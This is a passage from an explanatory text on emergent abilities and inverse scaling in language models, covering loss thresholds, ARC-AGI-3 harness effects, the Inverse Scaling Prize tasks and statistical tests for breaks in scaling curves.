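Suppose that N₀ is 1 billion, α is 0.25, L∞ is 1.7 and η is 2.2. The ability then appears at 0.5⁻⁴ × 1 billion = 16 billion parameters. If training on more text lowers L∞ to 1.6, it appears at 0.6⁻⁴ × 1 billion, or about 7.7 billion. A single loss threshold can therefore correspond to different size thresholds, which could explain why smaller models with more training sometimes outperform larger ones.

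### Continuous scores and the threshold

Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option and then with the Brier score, and the threshold stayed at about the same loss with both metrics.

The Brier score did improve somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. With four options, it is the sum of the squared errors in all four probabilities. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is correct and 2 otherwise. If each letter is correct a quarter of the time, its average is 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores

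0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

Neither model has learned anything about the questions, yet the second has half the Brier score of the first. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability, and the models reached such scores only after their loss had fallen below the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the BIG-bench tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had removed jumps by using the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing, so the smaller models' smooth improvement in score was not improvement at the task. The calculation depends on their guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If the guess is right, the reply is strong, because smaller models' scores can improve smoothly while staying below chance, even if only the largest model has the ability.

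Du and colleagues describe scores as climbing gradually, rather than jumping, once loss falls below 2.2. Their results therefore support emergence in the sense that an ability is absent and then present, but they are much weaker evidence that the change is sharp.

### What a loss threshold leaves open

Losses are comparable only between models with the same data and tokeniser, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one model's tokeniser divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 200, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. The models would fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 2.2, although both have a loss of 0.5 per character.

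A model's training loss also depends on the mixture of text. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4 on prose and 1.0 on computer code. Its average loss is 2.26 if code makes up 10% of the text and 1.98 if it makes up 30%, so a developer could move the model past the threshold by measuring its loss on a different mixture. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on the same public text and adjusting for vocabulary size. This would remove the differences caused by mixture and vocabulary, but two models that predict that text equally well could still have learned different things from their training data.

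Du and colleagues' evidence from models other than their own covers the general link between loss and scores but not the threshold. Most results from the LLaMA and Pythia families also fell on shared curves. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which early in training scored lower than smaller models with the same loss.

Neither family could be used to test the threshold itself, because no Pythia model beats chance on MMLU or grade-school mathematics, and the LLaMA developers did not release the checkpoints needed. The 28 smaller models also stayed near chance on the four tests. The figure of 2.2 is therefore based on three training runs on one dataset.

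Finetuning is a harder test for the definition. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues finetuned Pythia models, and many went from chance to well above chance on MMLU, although their pre-training loss was the same as before. So a loss threshold measured with few-shot prompts may show when models can use an ability without finetuning, but little about when they could learn it quickly. Du and colleagues limit their claim to prompted models and cite earlier work in which models with equal pre-training loss performed differently after finetuning.

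One of Du and colleagues' results counts against explaining the MMLU threshold entirely as the point at which models learn to handle lettered options. Their English reading test, RACE, also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples, but scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder. The multiple-choice format also can't explain the threshold in grade-school mathematics, where models write out their answers.

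Even if the threshold is real, the definition does not explain it. Pre-training loss is an average over all kinds of text, so there is no obvious reason why four tests should share a threshold. Du and colleagues mention a possible link with grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. They suggest that a model may master some patterns, such as addition, while still learning the rest of its data. This is a hypothesis, and it would not by itself explain why different skills appear at the same average loss. In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, models with similar average loss differed in ability, which is another reason not to treat loss as the cause.

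A loss threshold is still useful for planning, because developers who know it can use the scaling law for loss to estimate the compute needed to reach it. But someone must first train a model past the threshold, so the method cannot predict an ability that no model has shown. Ruan and colleagues' summary scores from other benchmarks are another possible scale axis, and unlike raw losses, they are comparable between families.

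### ARC-AGI-3 and models of unknown size

One of the most dramatic rises in a benchmark score in 2026 came from models whose scale outsiders could not compare. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize foundation launched the benchmark in March. The foundation's paper, revised in April, puts the best score at 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions. ARC Prize called it a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

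ARC Prize's results don't include Astra's parameter count, training compute or pre-training loss, so they can't be used to place the model on a scale axis. The absence-to-presence criterion therefore can't be applied, even though a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% looks like an ability going from absent to present. Breakthroughness can't be applied either, because it needs the models in order of size. The two scores come from different developers' models, and the results order them only by release date. A later model may have more parameters, better data, more finetuning or more practice at similar games.

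The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six reasoning levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost of the Standard run | Provider Adapter harness |
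|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

One model therefore has scores from 17.5% to 99.9%, with no change in its size or training. Reasoning effort is also a kind of scale, and it raises the same problem as parameters and compute. The Standard scores mostly rise when plotted against effort but mostly fall when plotted against cost, because the run with maximum effort was the cheapest.

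Harnesses had already made a large difference to earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Without them, a tester could have recorded that ability as absent when the model was mainly losing track of its earlier reasoning. A harness can also provide too much help. The Decoder describes a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

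Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers have objected to Astra's 99.9% score because rival developers cannot use the same harness. The Standard score is the better choice for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. The 99.9% score is more informative about whether Astra can solve the games at all, because the Provider Adapter harness manages the model's memory and does not contain solutions.

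ARC Prize was also surprised by how efficiently Astra played. Before the launch, it had expected AI systems to still need more moves than people even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had not based its expectation on a stated method applied to smaller models, so its mistake does not make the ability emergent under the forecast criterion.

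To apply the absence-to-presence criterion, OpenAI would need to test smaller models trained with nearly the same recipe as Astra, using the same harness and reasoning effort, and publish their sizes or training compute. If the smaller models scored near zero with the Standard harness but well above zero with the Provider Adapter, the ability would be emergent only under the Standard harness.

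## Performance that falls, or falls and then rises, with scale

The criteria for emergence are based on the assumption that scores rise with scale, but on some tasks larger models do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. Scaling is U-shaped if scores fall and then rise again in still larger models, and inverted-U if they rise first and then fall.

Most of the standard examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest described by McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) in *Inverse Scaling*. They suspected that training a model to predict human text rewards wrong answers on some tasks, so a model could get better at predicting text and worse at the task.

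### Present in smaller models, absent in larger ones

Reversing the absence-to-presence criterion defines a lost ability as one that is present in smaller models and absent in larger ones. A prize task called Modus Tollens seems to fit this definition. The model reads that if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It must say whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. In the model families tested, smaller models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%.

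However, the correct answer to every question is "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" gets full marks without using any logic. The small models' scores are therefore no evidence that they ever had the ability.

In Hindsight Neglect, another prize task, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt gives ten worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. For example, a player has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. Taking the bet was a mistake, but a model that follows the pattern in the examples would answer that it was right. Small models score about 50%, or chance level, and scores fall below that from about 10²² training FLOPs.

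The ability to judge a bet is absent at both ends of this fall, so the mirrored definition doesn't apply. The larger models have become better at following a misleading pattern. On a two-option test, every wrong answer follows the pattern, so models that score 50, 40, 30 and 20% follow it 50, 60, 70 and 80% of the time. Inverse scaling on one task can therefore be ordinary improvement on another.

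A task called Redefine comes closer to showing a real loss of ability. For example, it tells the model to redefine π as 462, then asks for the first digit of π. The smallest model beat chance in every family, but the largest failed to in over half of the families. This satisfies the mirrored definition, although a small model might choose 4 only because it has just appeared in the prompt.

The best evidence of a loss comes from following one model through training. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models, each at eight checkpoints, on ten prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA. On Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. The 12-billion-parameter model was among the best at this before its score dropped as training continued. No smaller model showed the same decline. In a regression on all 64 results,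 scores on this task rose with both size and training, so the drop was not visible in the overall trend. There was only one run of the largest model, though, so the decline could be specific to that run.

### Eleven tasks and four proposed causes

The contest attracted 99 submissions. Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples and show scaling curves for GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch tasks that exploited a quirk of one model family. The full set of models included GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT, Gopher, Chinchilla and several Anthropic series, some of them finetuned, with training compute from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Crowdworkers checked samples of the answers, because wrong labels can produce inverse scaling. They agreed with at least 98% of the labels on every winning task.

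Eleven entries won third prizes. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many entries did not show convincingly that the failures mattered in the real world.

| Task | What the model has to do | The misleading alternative | Proposed cause | Trend with PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence, mistakes included | Correct the mistake | Strong prior | U-shaped |
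| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Complete the saying as usual | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol or word | Use the normal meaning | Strong prior | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence containing a command | Obey the command | Strong prior | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument | Reject it, as people often do | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped |
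| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue it | Distractor task | Inverse |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignore the "not" | Distractor task | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Round to decimal places | Distractor task | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose new information that would help | Choose information already given | Distractor task | Inverse |
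| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome | Spurious examples | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a simple equation | Copy the most recent answer | Spurious examples | Positive |

A strong prior means text the model has learned outweighs the instructions in the prompt. Unwanted imitation means the model reproduces human errors found in its training data. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. Spurious examples are correct worked examples that happen to share a misleading pattern. McKenzie and colleagues offer these causes as hypotheses. The causes overlap, since ignoring an instruction in favour of a familiar phrase could also count as doing an easier task.

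Finetuning a model to follow instructions did not reliably help. On Resisting Correction, performance fell more steeply in two of the finetuned series, even though repeating a sentence is a simple instruction.

On the Prompt Injection task, the label can depend heavily on the size of the smallest model. Performance, which the organisers measured here by loss, improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs as models learned to copy the sentence, then got worse as larger models began to follow the command inside it. A model family therefore shows inverted-U scaling if it starts below that point, and only the decline otherwise.

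### Adding PaLM 540B

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. As scale increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, fell on four, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra.

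Performance can turn upward with scale and still end below where it started. PaLM 540B scored below the smallest PaLM model on four of the six U-shaped tasks: Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens. The upturns on Memo Trap and NeQA were slight and came only at the largest size.

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the shape. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor, which lowers their scores, and large models can ignore it and do the real task. Some invented figures for a two-option test show how this could work:

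| Invented two-option test | 0.1B | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved properly | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of the rest where the distractor decides | 0% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Score, with guessing on any other questions | 50% | 30% | 19% | 50% | 90% |

Neither skill gets worse as the models grow, but the score falls and then rises. The smaller models can't do the real task and the larger ones can, so the ability is emergent in the usual sense. The models with 0.1 billion and 100 billion parameters have the same score, although the smaller guesses every answer and the larger solves half the questions. A tester who treats a score near chance as proof that the ability is absent would miss it at 100 billion parameters.

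Changing the prompt also changed the trend. With one worked example, performance became U-shaped on three of the four remaining inverse-scaling tasks and flat on the fourth, Redefine. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, scores on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression and NeQA rose steadily with model size. This suggests that some of the lower scores came from how the models interpreted the task, so it would be misleading to call an ability lost if a single example restores it.

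With step-by-step reasoning, PaLM scored almost 100% on Modus Tollens at every size. This is one of the most impressive results, but it is less informative than the others because every correct answer in the task is "Yes". The worked example presumably ended with "Yes" too, so a model could have scored 100% by copying that answer.

### Do newer models still get worse?

In the first results from after the contest, McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did almost perfectly on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so it can't be placed precisely on a scaling curve.

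The best evidence from 2025 concerns a different kind of scale, how long a model reasons before answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) varied this for Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the prize tasks. Most scores stayed flat or rose with more reasoning. Accuracy on Modus Tollens was above 98% throughout, and most models were close to perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, however, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

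These scores show that some recent models can do tasks that most of the large models in the contest failed. But each comparison is between different amounts of reasoning in the same model, so it does not show whether larger models in a 2025 or 2026 family still do worse than smaller ones.

Gema and colleagues also built new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model has to work out how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and the prompt includes irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. A task can therefore show inverse scaling along one axis, such as reasoning length, but not along another.

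Other recent studies find related failures outside the prize tasks:

- *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against habits from training, such as a request for deliberately wrong answers. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 74% on the English version and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. The newer model was better but far from perfect, and the comparison does not isolate size.
- *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 7.7% of problems from standard benchmarks. It attributes this to prompts that lead larger models to overthink, and not to a lack of ability.
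- *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares models that process images as well as text. On 13 kinds of question, larger models did worse than smaller ones in at least three of four families. Reasoning about several views of a scene was the only kind where this happened in all four.

Inverse scaling therefore still occurs, but the last two studies show that the evidence for it depends heavily on the unit of comparison. Across enough individual problems or pairs of models, a larger model will sometimes score lower than a smaller one by chance. A decline across several model sizes on a large test is much stronger evidence.

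### One model changes the sign

The BIG-bench indices are negative when the best model is smaller than the worst one. Suppose four models score 50, 40, 30 and 20%. The range is 30 points and every step is 10 points, so

breakthroughness = −30 / 10 = −3.

If the developer adds one larger model that scores 60%, the best model is now the largest. The steps are 10, 10, 10 and 40 points, ignoring sign, so the median step is still 10, but the range has grown to 40:

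breakthroughness = +40 / 10 = +4.

A single model has reversed the result. The new value is the same as five models on a straight upward line would score, so breakthroughness cannot distinguish this U-shaped curve from a steady climb. Linearity is slightly more informative. It changes from −3 to +1.8, but a five-model curve that never falls scores at least 2, so a careful reader could infer a decline somewhere.

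The sign of breakthroughness can also depend on chance. If the added model scores 49%, the smallest model is still the best and breakthroughness stays at −3. A score of 51% would make it +3.1. On a 300-item test such as NeQA, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.9 points, so repeating the test could easily change the sign.

A curve counts as "U-shaped" if it turns up at all, but its breakthroughness is positive only if the upturn goes past the old high point. On four of the PaLM tasks, the curve turns up but ends below its starting point, so the smallest model is still the best and breakthroughness is negative.

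### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks that other researchers had called emergent, including MMLU. They grouped the questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance tended to fall and then rise with scale. On easy ones, it rose, dipped and then improved steadily. The two trends roughly cancelled until performance on the easy questions began to rise again, at about the scale where overall accuracy rose sharply.

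The following invented scores are for a four-option test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

| Invented scores (%) | 0.1B | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 30 | 40 | 35 | 60 | 90 |
| Hard questions | 20 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| All questions | 25 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 75 |

The overall score stays at chance for three models, although performance on both halves is changing.

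Wu and Lo measure performance with a version of the Brier score that ignores how probability is divided among the wrong options, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. One hard MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Smaller models assigned an average probability of 29% to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. This looks like the same distractor that misleads models on NeQA.

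However, the sorting method exaggerates the contrast. Wu and Lo measure each question's difficulty by the average score of all the models below the emergence threshold, and plot the trends of those same models. Suppose the smallest models give each of four options a probability of 25%, and somewhat larger models are no more accurate but give one option 70% and the others 10% each. If the larger models usually give 70% to the same option as each other, that option will be correct by luck on about a quarter of the questions. Sorting by score would label those questions easy and the rest hard. The probability of the correct answer would rise from 25% to 70% on the "easy" questions and fall to 10% on the "hard" ones, even if all the questions were equally difficult.

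Wu and Lo also use the groups to make forecasts. Using only models below the threshold, they fit one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, then average the two and convert the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while a sigmoid fitted to overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

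The ability is therefore emergent on MMLU under one forecasting method but not the other. This is weak evidence that anyone could have made the forecast in advance, because Wu and Lo picked the threshold by looking at the complete accuracy curve and chose the form of each fitted curve to suit the shapes they had already observed.

### Fewer successful runs

An average over training runs can also mislead. The average accuracy of four-layer models on Zhao and colleagues' counting task first fell and then rose as the models became wider, but the average among successful runs, those with at least 50% accuracy, kept improving. The overall average fell because fewer runs succeeded at some of the intermediate widths.

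Suppose that failed runs score 5%, and that the other figures are:

| Invented results | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Average score of successful runs | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Average score of all runs | 57% | 42.5% | 81.5% |

A successful medium-width model counts better than a successful narrow one, but training is less likely to produce it. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that medium-width models are worse at counting. A developer could deal with the lower success rate by training several models and keeping the best, which would not help if every run had got worse.

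The 50% cut-off could somewhat inflate the average accuracy of the successful runs. A run whose accuracy falls from 55% to 45% leaves the successful group, which raises that group's average. This matters less if most runs are far from the cut-off, as they are when scores form two well-separated clusters.

Even within one carefully controlled family, "larger" can mean wider or deeper, and the decline also depended on which. When Zhao and colleagues added layers instead of width, average accuracy did not follow a U-shape.

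### Forecasting from a falling curve

Suppose four models of increasing scale score 50, 40, 30 and 20%, and the next scores 60%. Extending the line predicts 10%, which is 50 points too low. Ignoring the trend and predicting another 20% would be closer, but still 40 points too low. A sigmoid can only keep rising or keep falling, so it also misses the reversal and predicts about 14%. Under the forecast criterion, the ability is emergent by any of these methods unless the allowed error is very large.

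According to McKenzie and colleagues, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4, but performance on Memo Trap kept falling with GPT-4. Both tasks had shown inverse scaling in earlier models, so a forecaster could not have predicted from that label alone which one would recover.

Knowing the probable cause of a decline helps only a little in predicting whether performance will recover. McKenzie and colleagues think distractor tasks and spurious examples are consistent with a later recovery, because a more capable model can work out the real task. They find strong priors and unwanted imitation harder to predict. But with PaLM, performance turned upwards on two of the four distractor tasks and two of the four strong-prior tasks.

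Performance that is flat or rising can also start to fall as models get larger. On NeQA, Gopher's scores held steady or improved up to about 7 billion parameters and then dropped. The forecast criterion does not count such cases, but a developer who relies on a model to resist injected commands would want to count unexpected declines too.

Lourie and colleagues describe emergence and U-shaped scaling as cases with a structural break, where the formula for one part of a curve does not apply to the rest. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the variety of scaling behaviours a major obstacle to extrapolation. A downward trend can therefore predict the next model's performance as poorly as a flat one.

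A forecaster might do better by looking for early signs of the real skill. In the invented distractor example, the 10-billion-parameter model has the lowest score of the five but is also the first to solve any questions properly. Giving that model a worked example, or checking its reasoning, might reveal the improvement before scores start to rise. Measuring the distractor separately is less straightforward because skill at the distractor may also contribute to performance on the real task, as Wei, Kim and colleagues point out.

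## Statistical tests for a break in a scaling curve

A structural break in a scaling curve is a point where one formula stops applying and another starts. No test can prove that a curve has such a break, because a smooth curve with enough bends can pass through any finite set of points. A test can only compare how well the data fit a curve with a break and smooth curves of a stated kind, such as straight lines or sigmoids.

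The result of a test for a break, like the success of a forecast, can depend on the choice of smooth curve. For example, on the invented scores of 0.2, 1.8, 11.9, 50.0 and 88.1%, a test that allows only straight lines on the percentage scale could report a break, while a test that allows sigmoids would find none.

### Three null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the default explanation that researchers try to rule out with a test. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05.

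One formula covers both kinds of break:

z = a + b × x + s × max(0, x − d) + h × J.

Here z is the log-odds of the score, x is the logarithm of model size and d is the location of the break. The variable J is 0 below the break and 1 above it. The constant s is the change in slope at the break, and h is the height of any jump.

| Question | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model above chance? | Its true accuracy equals the chance level | This model has at least a little of the ability |
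| Does the curve change slope? | s = 0, with no jump | One straight line does not describe all the models |
| Does the curve jump? | h = 0 | Two lines that meet at the break do not describe them either |

### Testing one model against chance

If each of n questions has a chance level c, the probability that a guesser gets k or more right is

P = Σ C(n, i) × cⁱ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

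where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. This is the binomial test. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 33 or more right about 4% of the time, so 33 is the lowest score that passes at the 5% level.

This test is easy to misuse when looking for emergence. Suppose a small model gets 31 right and a larger one gets 34. The p-values are about 0.10 and 0.03, so only the larger model passes, and a tester might report that the ability has appeared. But the difference between the models is 3 points, with a standard error of nearly 7, so the two models may be equally able.

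Failing the test doesn't show that an ability is absent. A model that gets exactly 25 out of 100 could have a true accuracy of up to about 34%. To claim absence, a tester should show that this upper limit is below some useful level, which takes many more questions. For written answers with very low pass rates, the tester can show this by sampling repeatedly with PassUntil.

### One line or two

Testing for a break in the curve requires several models. Suppose a researcher has eight and, before seeing their scores, suspects a break between the fourth and fifth. She fits one straight line to all eight scores, then a separate line to each half. For each fit, she calculates the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line.

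Two lines can't fit worse than one, because they have four constants instead of two. The F-test checks whether they fit better by more than the extra constants would achieve through luck:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (n − 4)].

The top is the improvement per extra constant. The bottom is the remaining error per degree of freedom, which is the number of scores minus the number of fitted constants. If the RSS falls from 120 to 30, then

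F = (90 / 2) / (30 / 4) = 6.0.

If adding a break removes three-quarters of the squared error in a fit to eight models, F is 6, which is below the 5% cut-off of 6.9. With 16 models and the same reduction in error, F would be 18 and the cut-off only 3.9.

An information criterion gives each curve a score for fit and adds a penalty for every constant. The best known is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, for which lower is better:

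BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n),

where k is the number of constants. In the example with eight models, it is 25.8 for one line and 18.9 for two. BIC therefore favours a break that the F-test did not find significant. It is lenient here: if a single line were true and the noise followed a bell curve, BIC would still choose two lines about 35% of the time.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found the opposite tendency in simulations of ecological monitoring data. Methods based on BIC rarely reported too many breaks but often missed real ones in short series, so the paper warns against reading a negative result as evidence of no change. Error rates evidently depend on the type of break, the noise and the search method. Researchers who test scaling curves should simulate their own design before trusting a cut-off from another field.

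### When nobody knows where the break is

Researchers usually pick the break after looking at the curve. With eight models, there are five places to split the curve that leave at least two models on each side. A researcher who tries all five and keeps the largest F could raise the probability of a false positive from 5% to as much as 25%.

A simple correction is to require p below 0.01 at each split. This raises the cut-off for F from 6.9 to 18. Fitting two lines must then remove 90% of the squared error that one line leaves, compared with 78% when the break's location is known.

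A less wasteful method is to simulate thousands of curves with no break, using the same model sizes and noise, and run the full search on each. The cut-off is the value that the largest F exceeds in 5% of these simulations.

Other methods look for several breaks at once. PELT, introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), divides a series into segments and minimises

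total cost of the segments + penalty × number of breaks.

The cost function measures how badly each segment fits the data. PELT is guaranteed to find the best division for the chosen cost function and penalty, but a lower penalty will produce more breaks. PELT returns the locations of the breaks without a p-value, so the researcher still needs simulations to learn how often PELT would find a break by chance.

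### Counting the constants

Fitting a curve cannot test its shape if the curve has as many constants as there are models. A general sigmoid has four constants: the floor, the ceiling, the midpoint and the slope. It can usually match any four rising scores exactly, so a perfect fit to the four Gopher models is no evidence that the true curve is a sigmoid. PaLM has only three sizes in Wei and colleagues' comparison, so many different sigmoids can match the same scores, some nearly straight and some almost vertical.

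Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more flexible formula. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x / d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁ × f),

where y is a measure of performance, such as error or loss, and x is the scale. Well below the break at d, the square bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well above d, it is a power law with exponent c₀ + c₁. The constant a is the limit that performance approaches at very large scale.

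The constant f controls how sharply the curve changes from one power law to the other. When f is 1, the term (x / d)^(1/f) reaches 10 at x equal to ten times d, but when f is 0.1, it reaches 10 at only 1.26 times d. The curve is continuous in both cases, so a "break" here is a bend that may be gentle or very tight.

The formula has three constants plus three for each break. With one break it has six, so fitting it to the eight GPT-3 models leaves two degrees of freedom. With two breaks it has nine, more than the number of models. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve. Their main evidence for it is that it extrapolates well. It gave the best forecast of held-out results on 75% of 20 language datasets, while the best of four simpler formulas did so on 10%.

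Caballero and colleagues define emergent behaviour as any scaling curve with at least one break. Every curve they plot is emergent by this definition, so the label is much broader than most readers would expect. Rejecting a single power law in favour of one with a break shows that the trend bends, but the researcher has to check f and c₁ to see whether the bend is sharp and large.

Ordinary loss curves can bend too. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss with the sum of two power laws and a constant, and also calls this a broken power law. If both terms shrink as compute grows, the one that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates. With the constant subtracted, the curve can then only get flatter on logarithmic axes, so this kind of break cannot describe an ability that suddenly improves.

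A sharp break also limits forecasting. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers on four-digit addition with between 144 and 1,008 examples, averaging results over more than 1,000 seeds at each dataset size. The curve broke at about 415 examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve only by including runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to about 415. Researchers whose data stop short of a sharp break may therefore be unable to predict what follows, however many runs they average.

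### The eight GPT-3 scores

GPT-3's three-digit addition scores, first discussed as an example of an apparent jump, are unusually good for a test of this kind because each comes from 2,000 problems. The sampling error differs greatly between models, so a fair comparison has to give each score the right weight. The deviance does this:

deviance = 2 × Σ [y × ln(y / ŷ) + (n − y) × ln((n − y) / (n − ŷ))],

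where y is the number of correct sums, ŷ is the number that the fitted curve predicts and n is 2,000. It is roughly the sum of the squared misses, each measured in standard errors. If the curve is right and the only noise is luck in the choice of problems, the deviance should be close to the number of degrees of freedom.

The table compares four curves that measure scale by the logarithm of parameter count. The plain sigmoid runs from 0 to 100% and is a single straight line in log-odds. The joined lines allow the slope to change, and the separate lines also allow a jump. The flexible sigmoid has no break, but its floor and ceiling can vary.

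| Parameters | Actual correct sums | Plain sigmoid | Two joined lines | Two separate lines | Flexible sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 350M | 9 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 760M | 6 | 2.5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 1.3B | 11 | 5.6 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 2.7B | 15 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| 6.7B | 18 | 62 | 48 | 19 | 18 |
| 13B | 168 | 156 | 130 | 168 | 168 |
| 175B | 1,608 | 1,595 | 1,616 | 1,608 | 1,608 |
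| Constants, including break location | | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Degrees of freedom | | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Deviance | | 91 | 38 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 5% cut-off | | 12.6 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 9.5 |

The test clearly rejects the plain sigmoid. Nearly half of the sigmoid's deviance comes from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which got 18 sums right when the sigmoid predicts 62. Adding a single change of slope doesn't fix the poor fit, because log-odds rise much faster between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters than on either side.

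Two separate lines, one for the six smaller models and one for the two largest, fit the scores very well, partly because a line can always pass through two points. The real evidence for a break is that the six smaller models follow a steady trend that predicts about 25 correct sums at 13 billion parameters, whereas the actual number was 168.

The flexible sigmoid fits almost as well without any break. The test rejects it only narrowly (p ≈ 0.04), because it predicts the same score for all five of the smallest models, though their scores drift upwards. The case for a jump over this smooth curve therefore depends mainly on whether the rise from 3 correct sums for the smallest model to 15 at 2.7 billion parameters is a real trend.

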